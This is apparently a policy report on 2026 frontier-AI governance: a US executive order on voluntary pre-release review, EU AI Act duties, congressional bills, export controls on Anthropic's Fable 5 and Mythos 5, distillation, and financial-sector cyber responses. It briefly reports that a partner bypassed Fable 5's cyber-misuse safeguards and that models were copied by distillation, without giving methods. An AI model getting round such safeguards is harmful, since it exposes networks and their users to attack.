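The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but Trump pulled it on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump publicly explained that he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China.

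The May draft and the final order ruled out licensing in the same words, so neither fitted some officials' earlier comparison of their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The main change cut the government's period of access from up to 90 days to up to 30.

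This was a bigger concession than it might appear. AISI estimates that defenders with access to closed models have a lead of four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. A full 90-day review would take up 43 to 75 per cent of that lead, and a 30-day review 14 to 25 per cent. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the time for testing it had to do anyway.

### What the agencies delivered

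On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose what it had produced. The benchmark and threshold are classified, as the order requires. The framework, which sets out the voluntary procedure, is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this did not mean the government would broadcast it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

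Reports conflict on whether AI companies saw the framework in advance. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had seen no details before a briefing on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement after that briefing.

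Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Several offices would share the work, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

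The voluntary US scheme excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. It would probably not have obtained those before release anyway. The exclusion matters more to American developers of open models, some of whom told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The preference for nearly finished models leaves another gap, because reviewers would probably never have seen OpenAI's research prototype from the July incident. Axios reported that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict internal use, but only after the developer has built, tested and handed over the model.

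In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By then, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit connected with its secrecy, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could matter a great deal to AISI, which depends on US developers for most of the strongest models it tests.

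The administration has meanwhile moved on to how companies run their models. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the first deadlines, announced on 3 December, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor with good access could examine a prototype that the June order would miss. But the accord is not binding, and the companies hire the auditors themselves.

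### How voluntary the US system is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one.

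The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the programme is therefore voluntary in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes a similar complaint, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested that the action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

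The GPT-5.6 episode shows that officials can get a delay by asking. It is weaker evidence that they can block a release, because OpenAI agreed to the request and officials soon approved the launch. OpenAI's motive can also only be inferred, since a company that sells to the government has other reasons to oblige it. Still, Section 3(c) protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits what officials can claim under that section but not their powers under export-control law.

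### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a category for the most powerful models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to it if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

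Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test the model, including by simulated attack, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber attacks.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants.

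When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, those powers would not take effect for almost four months, so a European authority that wanted to examine the model had to ask Anthropic for access. The Act's duties also depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, so the Commission has a weaker claim to examine a model that its developer keeps in-house.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in how well they attack software. But a developer can calculate it before training ends, without a classified test. The Act also covers open-weight models in this category, including Chinese ones offered in Europe, though the power to recall them is of little use once people have downloaded them.

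### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in whether a release needs approval and in who does the testing.

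The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original in July with support from Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it combined independent audits and incident reporting with uniform national standards, and its requirements depended on the developer's size. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally backed it.

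Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the current texts. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow.

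Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held, models would be completing tasks about 14 times as long as today's by the time those measures started.

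None of the three bills is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes a vote more likely, but the president could still veto the bills.

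| Design | Who decides | What triggers review | How long it lasts | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA's director sets the threshold, and the developer chooses whether to take part | A developer submits a model that may pass the threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |
| CAISI and AISI agreements | The developer and the test body | The developer offers a new model | As agreed | No |
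| EU AI Act | The developer tests, and the Commission enforces | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Continuous, with no waiting period | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A Commerce Department regulator, with independent testers | An advanced model | Set by the regulator | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator, with independent testers | A planned release | Until approval | Yes |
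| SAFE AI discussion draft | A Commerce Department regulator, with its own evaluators | Internal use or a planned release | Until the model meets the standards | Yes |

### One model under each design

Suppose a US company has built a closed model called Heron, about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A version is ready to launch on day 0. The company wants selected defenders to have it on day 30 and the public on day 60. These dates are invented, as are any below that are not based on a legal limit.

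Under the executive order, the company asks on day 0 whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The order sets no time limit for the answer. If the NSA takes five days to say yes and the company hands the model over that day, a full 30-day review ends on day 35, and the trusted partners get Heron five days late. If the reviewers find something alarming on day 20, they can ask for a shorter list of partners or a later launch. The company can legally refuse, but what happened to Anthropic may make it reluctant to do so.

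If the company has only a CAISI or AISI agreement, testers might receive Heron on day 0 and run it on their cyber ranges for two weeks. They then tell the company what they found. The company may strengthen its safeguards, but it does not need the testers' approval to launch on day 60.

In the EU the process starts much earlier. Suppose the company realises on day −180 that Heron's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission by day −166. It then carries out its own tests and risk assessment. If it has signed the code of practice, it normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by launch. It does not have to wait for a reply, so Heron comes out on day 60. If the company learns on day 70 that Heron has caused a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days under the code to report this. The Commission can then investigate and, if necessary, order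 the company to withdraw the model.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation evaluates Heron, and the launch goes ahead unless the regulator blocks it. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a slow regulator delays the launch, because the company must wait if it has no approval by day 60.

Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators already work inside the company. If employees want to start using Heron in their own research on day −60, the evaluators have to test it then and again before the public launch. This is the only design that clearly requires a government test before internal use. Even so, it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because a test run may not count as internal use.

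### Objections and replies

Critics immediately faulted the executive order for letting developers decline to take part. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stay out, the threshold is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that agencies have room to create incentives because the order doesn't specify the consequences of declining. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, expects that if most of the industry joins the scheme, it will become a standard that outsiders feel pressure to meet.

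Events so far support the lawyers more than Sanders, since the leading US developers have taken part. But they did so because of pressure rather than rules. A statute could state what officials may demand and let a court review a developer's refusal. A developer that gets a private request from the White House has neither protection, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

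Secrecy makes that harder to check. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model passes a classified threshold, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria. Foreign developers might also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Defenders of the order can reply that a developer may ask whether its model is covered, and that a published test soon loses its value because companies can train their models on it. Publishing the test might also reveal what the NSA knows about attacking systems, they can argue.

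Those are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide the procedure, including how officials choose the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one party's national committee early access before an election, but not the other's. There is no sign that this has happened, but with an unpublished list of partners, outsiders would have no way to find out. Similarly, Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work so that people can see and question it.

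Agencies may also lack the staff for this work. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the classified benchmarking would need or who should carry out the technical work. Specialists are scarce, and they are needed both to design new tests when models become too capable for the old ones and to read the records of long runs. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations, which would increase the supply of testers but also give more people access to an unreleased model. Centralising the work in government would make federal systems an attractive target for spies, because they would hold details of several frontier models.

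Developers' main complaint is that review slows defenders down. *The Gate With No Test Suite*, by the blogger sacredloopjason, quotes a statement in which OpenAI objected that the process keeps its most powerful tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. The objection has some merit, because attackers can use existing open-weight models while defenders wait for a better closed one. But a review need not keep a model from all defenders. OpenAI's chosen partners had GPT-5.6 for the 12 days before its general launch. Other defenders had to wait, probably including the small hospitals and utilities with the fewest security staff.

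## Restricting who may use a model

A model can still alarm a government that has already tested it. The US government and Britain's AISI helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, before its launch on 9 June 2026. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop supplying the model to foreigners without permission. The department used an export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before supplying technology to foreign countries or people.

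### Eighteen days in June

The order covered two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against cyber misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Techzine reported that some Glasswing partners could apparently still use the older Mythos Preview.

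Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News.

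| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for any foreign person | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed partners for Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
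| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with officials on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Noqta (2026), a technology site, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Commerce had given up none of its powers, so it would have had that option anyway.

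When access to Mythos 5 resumed, some of the organisations that had been due to get it were left out. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the organisations approved on 26 June were American. About 200 firms had used some version of Mythos through Glasswing before the shutdown, according to The Next Web (2026). At the start of July, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over the remaining domestic and international partners. By then no licence requirement blocked access, so the remaining limit rested on an understanding between the company and officials, and a foreign utility left off the list had no licence decision to challenge.

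### Why the government acted

David Sacks publicly gave the administration's account the day after the order, and Rozenshtein (2026) summarises it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared what the bypass made available to a working cyber weapon. The partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

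Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards but denies that this was serious. On 12 June it described the result as a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including several much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, also thought the government had overreacted and scored "an own goal".

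An unnamed source gave a different explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), saying that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls, which is narrower than denying that any such access took place.

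Later reports concerned SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which had joined Glasswing in early June. Two anonymous White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had submitted 111 organisations for approval and then added 50 more without promptly telling the government, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Checks on the additions found a Korean operator with suspected links to China. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, and that Anthropic did so at once, before anyone had threatened export controls.

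The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom denied having any China connections. Its own business in China is tiny, with seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. US officials were more worried about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. None of these reports shows that anyone in China used Mythos.

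Some critics think the security concerns were a pretext. The digital rights group EFF describes the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for autonomous killing or domestic spying. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, weakened the denial by publicly celebrating the order. Two weeks later, however, officials also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic.

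The bypass and the suspected Chinese access probably both mattered, because neither alone explains everything Commerce did. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not explain cutting off Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Worry about foreign partners would explain that, and also why the first exemptions went only to American organisations. But Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic had trained a new filter, which fits the explanation Sacks gave. Anthropic's figures show the filter blocking the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

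### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, usually works from published rules. Companies apply to it for licences, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the applications. BIS can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

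The Commerce Department gave Anthropic two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second could justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world, including Canadians, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

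It is even less clear whether anything was exported at all. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay where they are. US law treats some releases inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, for example, the law deems this an export to the engineer's home country. But this "deemed export" rule requires a release of technology or source code. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software does not count as an export, and the cloud industry has relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

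Commerce could respond that a model differs from other software because its answers can be used to copy it. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. BIS has also written that potential access to technology is not a release.

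Rozenshtein suggests another approach, treating a model's answers as the controlled technology. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and some answers about attacking computers might qualify. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce wrote its letter about the models and did not identify any answers, or any controlled items those answers would help build.

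The government has a much stronger legal case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights themselves, but Rozenshtein points out that those may be the very people a company needs to repair its safeguards. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, before a court had to decide any of these questions.

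### What the order achieved, and what it cost

The order, a single letter, took a model with hundreds of millions of potential users off the market in one evening, faster than any rule-making process could have. A government would want to act that fast if someone found a bypass that gave any Fable 5 user all of Mythos 5's abilities.

The order also gave officials leverage that the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 lacked. By the end of June Anthropic had promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued work already under way. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, what would make the next developer cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P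 Global, 2026).

Developers cannot know how serious a bypass must be before Commerce acts, because the department published no standard. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop all companies from releasing new models, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI and others have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards of other models. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said that the law did not require such a review. When a committee member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since agreed that both the old and the new safeguards are extremely strong.

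Nationality is also a poor way to judge who is dangerous. The letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital's security team. The order applied equally to both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Because the letter named two products, it did not cover rival models with similar abilities.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the exemptions rather than the testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote in late June. One argument for letting officials help pick them is that officials know more than a company does about foreign intelligence services and about which utilities matter most. But if officials choose one bank for early access, they also give it a commercial advantage over its competitors.

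In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could partly fix this under existing law by publishing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer faces the same control. The government could still send an emergency letter first. If the letter lapsed after two weeks unless officials gave written reasons, the government could still act quickly, and companies would learn what they had to fix.

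### Allied defenders

The 18-day shutdown mattered for defenders because it used up about 8 to 15 per cent of the lead that AISI estimates closed models have over open-weight ones. The loss was smaller for partners who kept Mythos Preview and larger for foreign partners waiting for Mythos 5, who were not the people Commerce said it was worried about.

At first, the order made no exception for allies, even though AISI had helped to test Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Some had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI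 models*, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also called for more control over their countries' supply of models.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, accepts that the order may have been disproportionate but thinks Europeans misread it as a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right, since American customers lost the models too. But a hospital that depends on a model for its defence is equally exposed whether a foreign government cuts it off on purpose or by accident.

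Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such work, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend a mix of cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing centres that can run models, shared regional capacity and open-weight models as a fallback.

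In June, an open-weight model on a domestic server would have kept working throughout, though it would have been some months behind the leading models. A guarantee of access would have helped only if the US government had signed it, because Anthropic could not have promised to ignore a legal order. Ordinary security work would have helped regardless. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the danger from losing access is mostly in the future, since basic failings such as unpatched systems still cause most successful break-ins. Faster models over the past six months have brought that danger closer.

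The suppliers of those fallback models saw the opportunity immediately. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Japan's Sakana offered one with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". All of these models must have been in preparation well before 12 June, but the order gave their makers a valuable sales argument.

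CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Price and ease of use were already drawing them towards Chinese models, so it is hard to tell how many switched because of the order. Switching also does not fully solve the problem. Customers can keep the weights they have downloaded, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict the next generation.

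### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and officials feared that American intelligence would be unable to read adversaries' communications. US companies often sold a full-strength product at home and a weakened one abroad.

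Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the export controls on encryption failed. Researchers published the mathematics, programmers shared free software that used it, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. The government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000, but some of the damage to defenders lasted longer. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked because many websites still accepted encryption that had been deliberately weakened for export.

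In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, lists encryption, night-vision equipment and commercial satellites among such cases. In his experience, strict controls encourage foreign customers to find other suppliers and foreign governments to develop them. But loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia, so he does not conclude that the United States should sell freely. He writes that there may be no right answer and that the best policy is to innovate faster.

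The encryption case is a very good guide to what will happen with open-weight models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, but a much worse guide to closed models. In the 1990s, a competent programmer in another country could read a published encryption method and write an equally strong program. Nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 from a paper, because its weights are kept on guarded servers and training a rival takes enormous computing power. That is why Commerce could make the model unavailable in an evening, while encryption kept spreading despite years of restrictions.

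The reason for control is also stronger than it was for encryption, which mostly protects its users, even if some of them are criminals or spies. A frontier model can be used to break into a network as well as to protect one. Delaying the spread of these models therefore has some value even when everyone expects them to spread eventually, because defenders can patch their systems in the months before attackers catch up. An export ban loses part of that value if it also stops allied defenders from patching.

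Woodward and Rogoyski see satellite navigation as a closer parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. One government could switch off GPS, which was not true of encryption, and even close allies paid to reduce their dependence on it. Building a frontier model is harder in one respect, because models, unlike navigation systems, become obsolete within months. Middle powers may therefore want independence as much as they did with GPS but achieve less of it.

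### Copying models by training on their answers

In theory, export controls on access would also make distillation harder. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Developers everywhere do use it, often to make small, cheap models from their own large ones, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is that companies distill models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products, so a company that uses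 them this way on a large scale may be breaking a contract.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is the main reason, American companies could regain a longer lead by detecting and blocking it. But if its role is minor, strict limits on foreign customers would lose those companies a lot of business and delay Chinese developers only slightly.

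Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Moonshot would have found it difficult to copy attack skills directly from Mythos 5, which went only to approved organisations, or from Fable 5, whose filters block most requests for help with attacks. It could still have copied general programming ability from Fable 5 or another American model, and AISI thinks that attack skills largely follow from that ability. The results therefore leave open whether Moonshot copied an American model, but they offer some evidence that filters on dangerous answers will not stop a rival from acquiring dangerous abilities.

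A nationality rule like the one in June would not stop copying either. Anthropic already prohibits use of its products from within China, but a determined copier can buy access through someone else's account. Developers have a better chance of detecting copiers by the unusual volume and pattern of their questions, though this requires monitoring customers more closely, including honest ones.

### Barring Chinese models from American systems

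Members of Congress have also proposed restricting Americans' use of Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples of American users.

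The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. They still consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Europeans voiced a similar worry about dependence in June. Dependence is less of a problem with downloaded weights, which keep working even if the supplier withdraws, but a company that has built its products around a foreign model still relies on the supplier for improvements.

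Other risks depend on how a company uses the model. A company that runs the weights on its own machines need not send any data to China, but the model may still write code with flaws that its maker trained in, deliberately or not. Such flaws could be very hard to find, which justifies more caution for a model that writes software for a power station than for one that drafts replies to holidaymakers. The chairs' focus on federal work and sensitive infrastructure therefore makes sense. The government can also enforce conditions on its own contractors far more easily than it can police every download.

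A ban would not stop attackers, who do not follow procurement rules, and it could deprive some defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2 in July when it could not get closed models to help. A water company or power operator under a strict ban could not do the same. Congress could allow the banned models on isolated machines during an investigation, or delay the ban until an American open model can do the same work. If it delays the ban, the chairs' proposal to support American open models would have to come first, rather than at the same time.

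## Protecting banks and critical infrastructure

These restrictions do not affect models that attackers have already downloaded, but governments can still get banks, hospitals and utilities to repair their systems before an attack. Governments started with finance, within days of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

Banks had good reason to worry. Many run decades-old software alongside the latest tools and depend on a few cloud companies for basic services, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. A flaw at one of those companies could affect many banks at once. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes International Monetary Fund staff, who warned that extreme losses from a cyber attack could make it hard for banks to raise money, cast doubt on their solvency and disrupt wider markets.

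### What the authorities did

In the week of the announcement, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. Authorities elsewhere followed within about two weeks. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer) and Retail Banker International reported most of these first steps. Binding rules came in June from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal use.

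| Authority | What it did in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Met bank chiefs in April to discuss the threat and their defences | None |
| Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and UK Treasury | Consulted the NCSC and the largest banks in April | None |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Asked banks in April whether they understood the threat and could respond | Part of ordinary supervision |
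| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Told banks in April to find and close weaknesses and to install patches promptly | A spokesperson's statement |
| South Korea's financial regulators | Held talks in April with industry groups and firms' security officers | None |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission | Said in April that it expected firms to maintain adequate protection | A reminder to licensed firms |
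| New York Department of Financial Services | Recommended that firms review how fast they find and fix flaws | A recommendation |
| CISA | Set repair deadlines on 10 June | Binding on federal civilian agencies |
| FedRAMP | Adopted matching rules on 16 June | Binding on cloud services in the programme |

The meetings and statements created no new duties for banks, but few banks would ignore supervisors' questions, because supervisors can already act against a bank with weak security. European supervisors told Reuters in April that they were not yet overly concerned and were using their existing checks on cyber resilience. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that regulators were still considering how to supervise these new capabilities. In South Korea, officials also discussed building an AI-based defence system that would respond to attacks in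 real time.

Relying on existing rules is reasonable up to a point, because a bank has to fix a dangerous flaw whether a person or a model found it. But banks may have set their repair deadlines when flaws took longer to find. New York's recommendation is meant to address that weakness.

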